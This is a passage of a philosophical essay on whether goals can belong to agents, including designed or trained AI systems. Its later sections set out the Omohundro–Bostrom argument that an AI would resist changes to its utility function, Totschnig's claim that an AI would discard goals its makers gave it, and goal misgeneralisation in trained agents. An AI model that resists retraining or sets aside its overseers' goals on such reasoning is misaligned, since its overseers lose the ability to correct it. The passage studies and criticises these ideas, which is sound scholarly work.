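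Korsgaard prefers a model from Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city with a constitution. The people of a city ask for something, its rulers decide whether to provide it, and its officers carry out the decision. Similarly, appetite proposes something, reason accepts or refuses it, and spirit (the part of the soul that includes anger and courage) carries out the decision. A city acts as a city only when a decision goes through its procedures. For example, a president who takes the country to war without the vote the constitution requires has usurped the legislature's role. Likewise, an action belongs to a person as a whole when it comes from her constitution, and not from something at work in her or on her.

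Her argument about how this works in a person starts from reflection. A thirsty woman is aware of her thirst, so she can consider whether to drink, and the thirst becomes a proposal that she can refuse. She can't avoid deciding, because doing nothing would also be a choice.

To decide whether to drink, a thirsty woman needs a principle. If she drinks because she is thirsty, she treats her thirst as a reason, and it would also be a reason on other occasions that were alike in the relevant respects. Korsgaard argues that if her decision had no bearing on any other occasion, nothing would distinguish her choosing to drink from her thirst simply moving her. There would be only a series of impulses, each briefly determining what she did, and no single agent to whom they all belonged.

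Korsgaard's example of this condition is Jeremy, a student who acts on each impulse and accomplishes nothing. He sits down to prepare for an exam, but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes in to find it, then meets a friend and follows him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having a drink, and by then he is in too much pain to study.

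Korsgaard argues that a person who acts on a principle can keep to an intention when something distracts her. The principle must be her own, because she would have no reason to accept one that was merely imposed on her. By acting on it, she makes herself into a single agent who can be the author of her actions. Korsgaard concludes that action is self-constitution, and that a person's actions are most truly her own when they unify her most completely.

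This removes the difficulty about which desire counts as the person's own. No desire does so in advance, because she makes a desire hers by adopting a principle of acting on it. In her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard herself draws a parallel between this account and theories of life. She writes that a giraffe is always making itself into a giraffe, by eating leaves and turning them into more giraffe. A person similarly has to keep making herself into the person she is, but she does it by choosing.

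### Harriet Smith, animals and criminals

Korsgaard uses Harriet Smith, a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*, as an example of heteronomy. When a farmer proposes to Harriet, Emma insists that Harriet must decide for herself but makes it clear what the answer should be, and Harriet refuses him. Harriet does choose, since nobody forces her and she follows Emma willingly, but Emma's judgement governs her life and her own plays almost no part.

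Harriet is much like Franklin and Graesser's agent whose only drive is to obey George. On Korsgaard's account, that agent falls short because it has never decided for itself whether George's orders are worth following. If it considered that question and concluded that George was a good judge of what is worth doing, its obedience would be more its own.

Korsgaard credits animals with more than Frankfurt does. In her later work, she argues that an animal's instincts do for it what principles do for a person, since they determine how it responds to what it perceives. A movement governed by its instincts comes from the whole animal, so it is the animal's own action. She calls animals autonomous in a limited sense, because their instincts are laws of their own nature. But people, unlike animals, can step back from their instincts and consider whether to follow them, so they have to choose the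 principles by which they govern themselves.

So far, any principle would seem to do, even a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains how Korsgaard gets from self-government to morality. People govern themselves partly through practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves. Camille, for instance, may value herself as an artist and as a French citizen, and each identity gives her obligations. But these identities bind her only because she endorses them, and she needs some identity of this kind because she is a reflective being who needs reasons. So when she values any of them, she also values her own capacity to reflect and set ends, which Kant called humanity. Korsgaard holds that Camille must then value humanity in everyone else to be consistent.

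A Mafioso fails this test, because he can't justify what he does by a principle that everyone could adopt. On Korsgaard's view, he therefore fails as an agent, and his crimes are less fully his own than an honest man's actions are. This is hard to accept as an account of ownership, because a murder that someone has planned for a year, in keeping with everything he values, seems as much his own as anything could be. Korsgaard allows that actions can be a person's own to different degrees, so the Mafioso still acts, though defectively, and is still responsible for what he does. But her view also implies that his devotion to the Mafia is less his own than a decent person's passing whim is hers, at least if the whim is harmless and she endorses it.

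### Laws that nobody has a reason to make

In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea raises a dilemma for anyone who holds that all practical authority comes from self-legislation, the giving of laws to oneself. If reasons already determine which law a person should give herself, her legislating is redundant. If no reasons determine this, her choice is arbitrary, because she could as well have adopted any other law.

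Korsgaard argues that people should legislate because they have to act and can't act without a principle. O'Shea thinks this gives them no guidance about which principles to adopt. Suppose the cellist is offered a place at medical school and has to choose between medicine and the quartet. Morality permits both, and she could live consistently as a doctor or as a musician. Korsgaard can say that the cellist needs some practical identity and that either would do. But that doesn't tell her which to choose, and her endorsement can't settle the question because she is still deciding what to endorse.

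One response is to accept the arbitrariness. The philosopher Sharon Street, whose constructivism follows Hume rather than Kant, holds that an agent's values depend on the agent's own judgements and need only be consistent with one another. O'Shea finds this unacceptable because it makes all value relative to what a person happens to care about.

The problem may be less serious for an account of goal ownership than for an account of morality. Reason didn't require the cellist to love the cello, but her love of it is no less hers for that. O'Shea's objection is more serious for the claim that reflection makes her love hers. If her reflection could draw only on what she already cared about, then those existing concerns, rather than her reflection, made it hers, and they may have come from a parent or a teacher.

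O'Shea prefers an older idea of self-legislation, which he finds in the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff. On this view, a person makes an existing law her own by understanding why it has authority over her. O'Shea adds that she may also have to bring her feelings into line with it, because someone who deeply resists a law she thinks she should follow is still estranged from herself. This separates two questions that Korsgaard joins: what gives a principle its authority and what makes it a person's own. It also means that somebody else can have formulated the principle first, which is promising for any agent that has a designer. However, the view requires values or reasons that don't depend on anyone's choice, and many constructivists took up constructivism to do without them.

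One objection to Korsgaard's argument about humanity, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a condition of something's value need not itself be valuable. Nobody could enjoy a concert without oxygen, but it doesn't follow that oxygen is enjoyable. Likewise, people could value nothing without the capacity to reflect, but it doesn't follow that the capacity has value. Korsgaard replies that some principles are constitutive of rational activity, as providing shelter is constitutive of being a house. A builder who asks why a house should keep the rain out doesn't understand what a house is.

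### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch attacked this reply in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagines someone who is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aims constitutive of agency. A shmagent does things, though they aren't strictly actions. This person can accept Korsgaard's claim that nobody can be an agent without certain principles and still ask why he should care about being an agent. Similarly, trying to checkmate the opponent is part of playing chess, but this gives nobody a reason to play.

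Defenders answer that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. Luca Ferrero argued in 2009 that a person can give up chess by deciding to do something else, but deciding to give up agency would itself be an exercise of agency. Even asking why one should be an agent is an exercise of agency, because it is a search for reasons. Enoch replied that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to try to win it. A man whose captors made him play chess every day could reasonably move his pieces without caring who won.

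Ferrero's answer seems to show that a person can't raise the question from outside agency. Enoch is still right that this doesn't give the person a reason to care, but Korsgaard may not need such a reason to account for goal ownership. If owning a goal consists in having adopted it as a unified agent, a shmagent doesn't own goals, whether or not he has a reason to care.

Shmagency is hardly a real option for human beings, because a person with a working mind can't help reflecting. But an engineer can build a system, such as the delivery robot, that plans, moves and corrects its errors without ever considering whether to accept its motives. Whether to build an agent or a shmagent is therefore a practical decision for the machine's makers rather than for the machine.

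### Is it wrong to build a Kantian machine?

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that Kantians should not make that decision in favour of agency. He was criticising machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that can act morally. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White sets out Tonkens's argument in detail and replies to it.

Tonkens holds that a Kantian moral agent must be both rational and free, and that a free agent must be able to act wrongly. Machine ethicists want a robot that reliably does right because it has to follow its programmed rules. Such a robot would be heteronomous, so it wouldn't be a Kantian agent. If engineers built a free one, Tonkens thinks they would violate Kant's own principles. One of these forbids treating a rational being merely as a means, but the reasons people give for building moral machines all concern human purposes. Another requires people to act only on principles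 they could will everyone to follow. Tonkens considers it hypocritical to make a machine live by rules that prohibited making it.

The machine could presumably work this out too. Tonkens imagines that a consistent Kantian machine would conclude that its own existence was morally abhorrent, and he takes seriously the possibility that it would destroy itself.

White replies that Tonkens leaves out conscience. For Kant, a person who has followed her conscience has done all that anyone can demand of her. If engineers created a moral machine in good conscience and let it follow its own, it would exist as an end in itself and would have no cause for self-disgust. White also revives Laszlo Versenyi's 1974 argument that a moral agent's standing does not depend on whether its body is human or mechanical. Versenyi concluded that people who could further moral ends by building such agents would be wrong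 not to, because they would be neglecting one of their natural gifts.

Versenyi's conclusion is too strong. Kant thought people should develop their talents, but he left them much freedom to choose which ones. Otherwise the same argument would require everybody to have as many children as possible. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, take nearly the opposite position. They argue that robots can't meet Kant's standards for moral agency, and that preventing them from becoming moral agents is permissible because the intention accords with respect for human life and its rational nature.

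The reply from conscience is more successful, but it must add that Kant's principle forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. Parents may hope that a child will one day help on the farm, and they wrong the child only if they care about nothing else. So Tonkens's observation about why people want moral machines shows what the builders would have to give up, not that building one must be wrong. A hospital that bought a Kantian delivery robot would have to let it refuse deliveries, and perhaps let it leave. Few hospitals would buy one on those terms, so Tonkens's argument weakens the commercial case for such machines more than the philosophical one. Versenyi himself conceded that a free and rational machine couldn't also be perfectly safe.

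### Whether real autonomy would make a machine ethical

Hooker and Kim (2019) are more optimistic in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. (John Hooker, a professor of business ethics and operations research, is not the Hooker who wrote about cheetahs.) They complain that Franklin and Graesser, and Luck and d'Inverno, defined autonomy as independence, which makes an autonomous machine seem bound to be a threat. They argue that autonomy in the Kantian sense rules out unethical action.

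Hooker and Kim count behaviour as autonomous action if it can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation, but a man who holds his breath to cure his hiccups also has a reason. The reason needn't be a good one, but it must be coherent enough to explain what he did. Hooker and Kim add that if a reason justifies an action for one agent, it does so for every agent to whom it applies.

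Hooker and Kim derive the generalization principle from this. It requires that an agent can rationally believe her reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. Someone who lies merely because it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop being convenient. The office workers who lied to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank was hiding pass. They wanted to avoid giving the family away, and lying would still serve that purpose even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them. Hooker and Kim conclude that unethical behaviour rests on incoherent reasons, so it is never an autonomous action.

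Hooker and Kim apply the test to a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren on non-emergency trips to save time. If every ambulance did this, drivers would start ignoring sirens, and the siren would no longer save any time. A programmer could try to hide the problem by writing a separate rule for each route and hour of the day. Each rule would apply so rarely that its general adoption would do no harm. Hooker and Kim therefore require the machine to test its real reason, which is to get patients to their destination faster, without limiting it to particular routes or times. They also hold that a neural network's output is a cause of behaviour and not a reason for it, so a machine that runs on one would have to produce reasons as well.

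The argument depends on moving from reasons that justify an action to reasons that explain it. A justification must plausibly hold for everyone in the same position, but an explanation doesn't have to. A swindler lies because he wants money and believes that his victim will trust him, and he counts on other people being more honest than he is. His reasons explain the lie without justifying it, and Davidson would have counted it as his action.

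Even if the argument succeeded, its reassurance would depend partly on the definition of autonomy, since a machine that deceived people would not count as truly autonomous but would still have deceived them. Hooker and Kim accept that independence without autonomy is dangerous, and want policy to ensure that machines have both. They offer no engineering method for this and call for a better concept of autonomy first.

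Passing their test also doesn't show that a goal belongs to the machine. The delivery robot takes dressings to the fourth floor because the dispatcher ordered it to. The plan passes because every robot with such orders could do the same without defeating the purpose, but the goal is as much the dispatcher's as before.

### Could a machine give up its final goal?

Korsgaard's agent can reconsider any of her ends. Much of the literature on advanced AI assumes that a rational machine could not, or at least would not. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a self-improving system would normally protect its utility function, the formula that scores how good each outcome is. One of his examples is an agent that loves books. If someone changed its utility function so that it enjoyed burning them, it would later destroy the books it now wants to preserve, so it has strong reason to prevent the change.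 Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Suppose the delivery robot has become clever enough to rewrite its own goals. Its utility function U counts delivered boxes, and it considers switching to V, which counts tidied shelves. The robot predicts the following results.

| Choice | Boxes delivered (U) | Shelves tidied (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep U | 1,000 | 0 |
| Switch to V | 10 | 5,000 |

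The robot has U when it makes the choice, so it compares 1,000 with 10 and keeps U, even though switching is much better by the standard of V. The same reasoning applies whatever U is, and greater intelligence only helps the robot see the consequences of switching more clearly. Bostrom allows for exceptions, for instance if others could inspect an agent's goals and would cooperate only if those goals were different. Even then, the agent judges the change by the goal it is about to give up.

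Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and tries to refute it. He uses "full autonomy" only for the capacity to decide for oneself what one's goal will be. He admits that two obvious objections aren't enough to defeat the argument. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, so machines might too. Defenders can answer that people never had a single well-defined goal, because evolution left them with a muddle of instincts and social influences. The second is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a sign of intelligence. Defenders answer that it may be a sign only of human intelligence.

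Totschnig's main objection to the finality argument is that an agent's final goal depends for its meaning on the agent's understanding of the world, so the two can't be treated as separate. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that turns the whole universe into paper clips because someone gave it the goal of making them. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, Totschnig asks whether these objects would still count as paper clips once there was no paper left and nobody to clip it. Defining the goal in technical terms doesn't remove the problem, because technical definitions rely on scientific theories that may be wrong. An engineer today who received an old instruction about "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, would have to decide how to interpret it.

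Bostrom accepts that an AI might have to reinterpret its goal after the equivalent of a scientific revolution. Totschnig thinks this is already full autonomy for all practical purposes, since the agent determines what its goal will be. That seems overstated, because an agent can interpret a goal unpredictably without choosing it. If the hospital renumbers its wards, the robot has to work out where "ward 6" now is, and it may reach a conclusion that surprises the dispatcher, but it is still trying to carry out the dispatcher's order. The unpredictability is nonetheless a reason to worry about controlling the machine.

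Totschnig also argues that a general AI would question whether the goal its makers gave it is valid. Its broad understanding of the world would include the nature of goals, so it would know that a goal gets its force from some value or principle that the goal is supposed to serve, and is "irrelevant and moot" without one. The AI would therefore adopt only a goal that seemed valid by the values it recognised. It might find those values in the objective world, in its own reason, in its evolution or in its own will, and Totschnig expects its original goal to change in every case.

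Omohundro and Bostrom disagree with Totschnig about what a final goal is. They treat it as a fact about how an agent chooses. The robot's final goal is whatever standard it uses to compare outcomes, and it can use that standard even if nothing justifies it. Totschnig treats a goal as a claim about what is worth doing, and an agent that finds the claim groundless has no reason to keep acting on it. This disagreement resembles the one between Hume, who held that reason only finds means to ends people already have, and Kant, who held that reason can also judge the ends.

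Totschnig's premise is plausible for people, since someone who became convinced that her cause was worthless would usually lose heart. But knowing that a goal has no justification is different from being disposed to drop it. A person may finish a crossword knowing that nothing of value depends on it. A machine could likewise write an excellent essay on why the number of paper clips doesn't matter and then go back to making them, because the essay's conclusion doesn't change the formula it uses to compare outcomes.

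To rule this out, Totschnig has to assume that the machine cares about acting only on valid goals. Defenders of the finality argument can then reply that this concern was its final goal all along, and that the machine gave up only a subordinate one. If he answers that the machine revised its goal without relying on any standard it already had, the revision looks arbitrary. This is O'Shea's dilemma again, but here a designer may have chosen the standard.

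Neither side can therefore reach its conclusion from rationality alone. Whether an artificial agent would keep its goal depends on how its builders or its training connected its beliefs about its goals to its actions. Totschnig concludes that fear of a paper-clip machine is unfounded, but that doesn't follow if someone could build one without that connection. The finality argument also doesn't show that every capable system will protect its goal, because it covers only systems that choose by a fixed standard.

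In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) questions whether real systems would choose in that way. Dennis points out that the finality argument assumes an agent with a perfect model of the world, and no such agent can exist. An agent might therefore take an action that changes its utility function without foreseeing the change. Limits on time and memory also force practical systems to use methods other than picking the action with the highest expected score, and some of those systems might alter their goals on purpose.

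The unforeseen changes would refute the claim that a machine's final goal can't change, but they wouldn't make the new goal the machine's own. A man who tries heroin out of curiosity, without expecting to want it again, may end up with a new overriding goal. If he objects to that goal, he is in the position of Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

Dennis also doubts that a fixed final goal rules out full autonomy. She imagines a machine whose highest standard is the good of humanity and that adopts and drops lesser goals, such as making paper clips, according to what people need. Most observers would call it autonomous even though its highest standard never changes. Frankfurt would probably agree that permanence is no obstacle, since a person can be wholeheartedly committed to something she couldn't bring herself to give up. He would ask whether the machine had ever considered its commitment to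 humanity and been satisfied with it, which a machine with an unchanging utility function may or may not have done.

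## Whether designed, evolved or trained goals can belong to the system

The man who tries heroin out of curiosity may object to the goal he ends up with. If he came to approve of it instead, the goal would be his own by Frankfurt's test, even if someone had secretly drugged his food to make him approve. Some philosophers disagree, because they think a goal's history can stop it from being a person's own, however well it fits the rest of her mind. This would matter a great deal for artificial agents, because somebody built them all.

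### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele described the best-known case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive. He also hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's hierarchy of values and erase every value that competes with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. She fully supports her new priorities when she reflects critically on them.

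Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and that Beth, who has been manipulated, isn't, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, no account based only on an agent's present structure is complete. Cyr explains that this is a popular objection to Frankfurt's account, because a manipulated person can meet all its conditions. Beth, for example, wants to do philosophy, wants that desire to move her, and has no reservations about it.

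The test of dependence rules out Beth's new goal only at first. Her life may come to depend on philosophy, as the manipulated woman's life came to depend on her ambition.

Frankfurt accepted the consequence. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes his reply that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way", as long as the desire fits well with the rest of his psychology. Frankfurt has a point, since philosophy is what Beth cares about today. But he gives no weight to the years she spent working out what she valued.

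Mele's more recent cases make Frankfurt's position harder to accept. In one, a woman who became exceptionally kind through hard work wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer and acts on them. Many people would hesitate to blame her. However, these cases are about moral responsibility, which isn't the same as goal ownership. Someone could think the desire to kill is now her own and still excuse her because of how she got it.

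### Which histories count

John Christman proposed a historical condition for autonomy in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). On his view, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. A cellist whose parents steered her towards music can meet this condition if she looks back at how they did it and doesn't mind.

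If Beth had known what the dean was doing, she would have resisted at first, but by morning she might be grateful to him. Christman can disregard her gratitude if the brainwashing inhibited her reflection, but she seems able to reflect as well as Ann. He would have to say that replacing the values a person uses to reflect itself inhibits reflection. That is plausible, but parents also supply many of the values their children later use to judge their upbringing.

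Mele holds that a person authentically has a desire or value only if nothing compelled her to have it, apart from compulsion she arranged herself. A smoker, for example, might ask a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes. In the standard case, the influence bypasses her capacities for controlling her own mental life. For this to count as compulsion, her psychology must also prevent her from taking steps to get rid of the resulting attitude or greatly weaken it.

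In the 2025 paper, Mele defends a narrower claim. A person doesn't act freely, and isn't morally responsible for what he does, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he didn't consent and for which he isn't responsible, radically changed his values and made the action attractive.
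4. Because of the change, either he can't intentionally do otherwise, or his only ability to do otherwise comes from implanted values that are radically unlike the ones he lost.

The words "very recent" allow that Beth's love of philosophy could become her own after she has lived with it long enough.

This condition is negative: it requires only that an agent *lack* a certain kind of past. Other philosophers require a past of the right kind. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a responsible agent must have come to see herself, on the basis of evidence, as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly praise or blame. Mele replies with the example of Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next day he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Few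 people would deny him credit just because the belief came from surgeons. Fischer still favours a positive condition in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021).

Positive conditions also face a regress. *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive* (Taylor, 2015) describes the philosopher Mikhail Valdman's view that an agent acts autonomously only if she has deliberated about whether the desires behind her action are worth keeping. Deliberating is itself something she does, so it would be autonomous only if she had deliberated before it, and so on without end, but no one has an infinitely long past. A negative condition avoids this regress because it requires nothing of an agent's first goals.

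The regress matters because nobody chooses the values they start with. Mele imagines Mickey, a nice little boy who is only just old enough to be responsible for anything. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. The philosopher Michael McKenna argues that a child's starting values are "dumb luck", so their source can't affect whether his first responsible actions are free. Mele answers that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and changed some of it, so he had some control over his values, which the manipulation overrode. This answer seems right, and it suggests that manipulation can override an agent's control over its values even if the agent isn't fully reflective.

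### A life designed from the start

Beth had values of her own before the dean interfered. Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) describes a case in which the agent has no earlier values. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the state of things at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Because she wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, she uses her complete knowledge of the universe and its laws to assemble a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who is rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later, he considers what to do, judges one action best, and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

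The zygote argument has two premises:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie isn't free or morally responsible.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no significant difference in this respect between Ernie's zygote and any other.

It follows that nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible. Mele doesn't endorse the argument, but it is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to excuse Ernie without excusing everyone. He also points out that, strictly speaking, Diana doesn't manipulate Ernie, because he didn't exist when she acted.

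Fischer rejects the first premise. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he imagines an ordinary couple who conceive Ernie with equally specific intentions about what he will do in thirty years. Their intentions seem irrelevant to whether he is responsible when he does it. Mickelson suggests that Ernie's difficulty is really luck in his makeup, because he didn't create himself in the way freedom requires. If so, the difficulty doesn't come from determinism, and everyone shares it.

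For goal ownership, it is better to say that Ernie's goals are his own. If the same zygote had formed by chance, he would have had the same childhood, made the same friends and come to the same conclusions about what matters. It is hard to see how those thirty years could give him goals of his own if the zygote formed by chance but not if Diana planned it. Her plan may make her, as well as Ernie, responsible for what he does, but his goals are still his.

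### Design, upbringing and evolution

At least three things could explain why design might threaten ownership when upbringing and evolution don't: the designer's intention, the bypassing of the agent's capacities, and continued control. The table below compares them in five typical cases.

| Origin of the goal | Did anyone intend the agent to have it? | Did the process bypass the agent's existing capacities? | Does anyone keep control afterwards? |
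|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No, there were none | No |
| Ordinary upbringing | Often | Sometimes | For some years |
| Diana's design of Ernie | Yes | No, there were none | No |
| Beth's brainwashing | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Programming a new delivery robot | Yes | No, there were none | Usually |

The most obvious difference between a designer and natural selection is that only the designer intends the result. But Beth's new values would seem just as foreign to the life she had built if lightning, rather than the brainwashers, had rearranged her brain in exactly the same way. Intention also isn't enough to undermine ownership, since many parents deliberately bring up a child to love music or be honest, and those values can still be the child's own.

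Continued control doesn't explain the cases either. Beth's new values would be no more her own if the dean died the next day. Likewise, a system doesn't gain goals of its own by losing its last supervisor, as the example of the abandoned delivery robot showed.

Bypassing explains the most. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists the capacities that philosophers usually mean when they talk about bypassing, including those for critically assessing, endorsing and sustaining one's values. The dean bypassed all of these. A good teacher engages them by giving a pupil reasons and letting her disagree. Upbringing can go wrong in the same way as brainwashing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if indoctrination destroyed a person's ability to question her own attitudes, her "programmers" would in effect govern her.

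However, bypassing can't count against an agent's first goals, because the agent has no capacities yet to bypass. In this respect, the delivery robot is like Ernie and a newborn baby. But that isn't enough to make the robot's first goals its own, since the setting on a new thermostat bypasses no capacities either, and it isn't the thermostat's own goal.

### Goals that a robot cannot shed

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that robots cannot be responsible because engineering them is too much like manipulation. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They object that such a robot would owe its character to other agents because engineers gave it these capacities. On their view, adding more capacities to the next model would not solve this problem.

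Hakli and Mäkelä rely on a remark of Mele's about an agent that a devil creates with attitudes already in place. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's control over its mental life, because that control doesn't exist yet, but Mele still counts the attitudes as compelled if the agent can't shed them. Hakli and Mäkelä think every robot is in this position. It can learn, and may surprise its programmers, but it needs some built-in objective to do anything, even to learn. Their example is a reward function, the formula that scores how well a learning system is doing. The robot can't shed this objective, so they conclude that neither the objective nor what the robot does because of it is autonomous.

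The argument seems to rule out too much, since people also don't choose hunger or the fear of falling and can't shed them at will. Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of compulsion needn't be an agent, so they can't exempt these drives just because evolution has no intentions. They contrast robots with an imaginary soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, comes to doubt everything his father taught him, and ends up a peace activist. But he too presumably relied on something he hadn't chosen, such as his discomfort at other people's suffering.

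Mele's theory doesn't treat design itself as the obstacle either. He describes Athena, who is created by magic as an adult but can shed any of her attitudes. If such a being is possible, Mele thinks she could have her values autonomously from her first moment. A robot that could revise each of its goals in light of the others would be rather like Athena, even if it couldn't drop all of them at once. The problem Hakli and Mäkelä found therefore applies to robots with an objective they can never reconsider, not to every robot that has a designer.

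### Popa's argument from human goals

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues more directly that an AI system's goals belong to people. Popa accepts that an advanced system can have behavioural autonomy and may set some goals, but regards those goals as sub-goals of a higher goal that people set when they designed the system.

Popa then considers Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency, the last of which requires a system to act according to a goal or norm. An animal can meet this condition by acting to survive and reproduce, even if it can't represent these goals. Popa grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency because they can meet the condition too, but holds that their norms come from the people who research, design and approve them. Popa thinks this would be true even of artificial life that could reproduce, because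 the research project's goals would explain why it had offspring.

One of Popa's examples is a program that monitors its user's mental health. When its information is unclear, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user to seek help. The program's internal workings don't fully explain this caution. Part of the explanation is that its designers wanted people to seek help.

Popa uses this to answer Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody controls what they learn well enough to be responsible for it. Suppose the program wrongly concludes that a user has recovered, and she becomes ill again. Popa argues that the responsibility traces back to the designers who chose the program's purpose and the people who approved its use, and that an AI system can't be morally responsible.

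The conclusion about responsibility is sensible for a program like this one, but designers can be responsible for a machine whether or not its goals are its own. Similarly, parents may have to pay when their toddler throws a cup through a neighbour's window, even though the wish to throw it was entirely the toddler's.

Popa's argument about the goals themselves depends on the contrast between animals and artefacts, and selective breeding blurs that contrast. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep, so human goals explain a collie's urge to herd. Yet the urge seems to be its own. A collie will try to herd children in a park, where this serves no shepherd's purpose, and it becomes restless if it never gets to herd.

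Dependence on a designer therefore rules out *sole authorship*, the claim that a goal came from the system alone, but not ownership. Few people's goals came from them alone either, since parents, teachers and natural selection helped shape them. Popa may still be right that the monitoring program doesn't own its goal, but the better reason is that the program has nothing at stake and can't consider whether to help anyone. Both would be true even if it had assembled itself by accident.

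### A goal that nobody intended

Popa's argument is easiest to apply when a system pursues the goal its designers intended, which doesn't always happen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents that learned goals nobody had intended. They trained the agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network so that it becomes more likely to do whatever has earned reward.

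In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids pits and enemies, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the level. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right.

During training, an agent that aimed for the coin and an agent that aimed for the end of the level would have earned the same reward:

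| | Reward for an agent that seeks the coin | Reward for an agent that seeks the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels, coin at the end | 10 | 10 |
| Test levels, coin elsewhere | 10 | 0, unless the coin is in its path |

(The figures assume that the agent survives the level.) The rewards therefore did not favour either goal during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over pits and avoided enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

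Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal, whereas an agent that fell into a pit would simply have failed. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small percentage of levels. Agents ignored the coin less often as that percentage increased.

Later research found similar failures. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a certain order while an expert partner showed the way. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2023) reported a method that solved the CoinRun problem without new reward information from the altered levels, so the failure isn't inevitable.

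In CoinRun, reaching the end was neither the researchers' goal nor a sub-goal of theirs, since the agent pursued it at the expense of the coin. Popa could reply that the agent was malfunctioning by its designers' standard, and that they should have varied the training levels. This reply correctly identifies the mistake and who made it, but the designers still didn't want the agent to run past the coin.

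The experiment also raises a difficulty for Hakli and Mäkelä, who treat the reward function as the attitude that guides a learning robot. The training program used the reward to adjust the network, but the finished agent didn't use it to choose its moves. Whatever the training had left in the network guided those choices. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that the agent can't shed this either, but then the goal it can't shed would no longer be one that a programmer wrote.

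A goal might have no owner, so the fact that it belongs to nobody else doesn't make it the agent's own. A shopping trolley with a bent wheel veers left although nobody wants it to, and veering left isn't the trolley's own goal. Unlike the trolley, the agent gets round obstacles on the way, which is good evidence that it is pursuing something, but not that the goal is its own.

The agent may not even have had one definite goal. In CoinRun, it would behave much the same whether it sought the end wall or simply kept moving right. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) examined a related network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and they concluded that it pursued several goals depending on the context. They also identified eleven channels, or parts of the network's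 internal activity, that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by changing them.

Human appetites show that a goal can be a person's own even when it no longer serves the purpose that explains it. People probably like sweet things because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but many now buy diet drinks that contain almost no energy. A woman's taste for these drinks is her own because she enjoys them, has built habits around them, and can decide to give them up, even though nobody designed the taste and it doesn't help her survive. The CoinRun agent has nothing comparable, because reaching the end of a level doesn't help to maintain anything else it does, and it can't consider whether the end is worth reaching.

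If the researchers trained the same agent further, with the coin in random places, they would replace its goal much as the dean replaced Beth's. But it would be odd to say that they had imposed a foreign goal on it, because the agent could not assess its goals, so retraining would bypass no such ability. An agent that could assess its goals, and had revised some of them for reasons, would be more like Beth. Retraining could give that agent goals that were less its own than its earlier ones, even if the same engineers had supplied both.

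## Language-model agents

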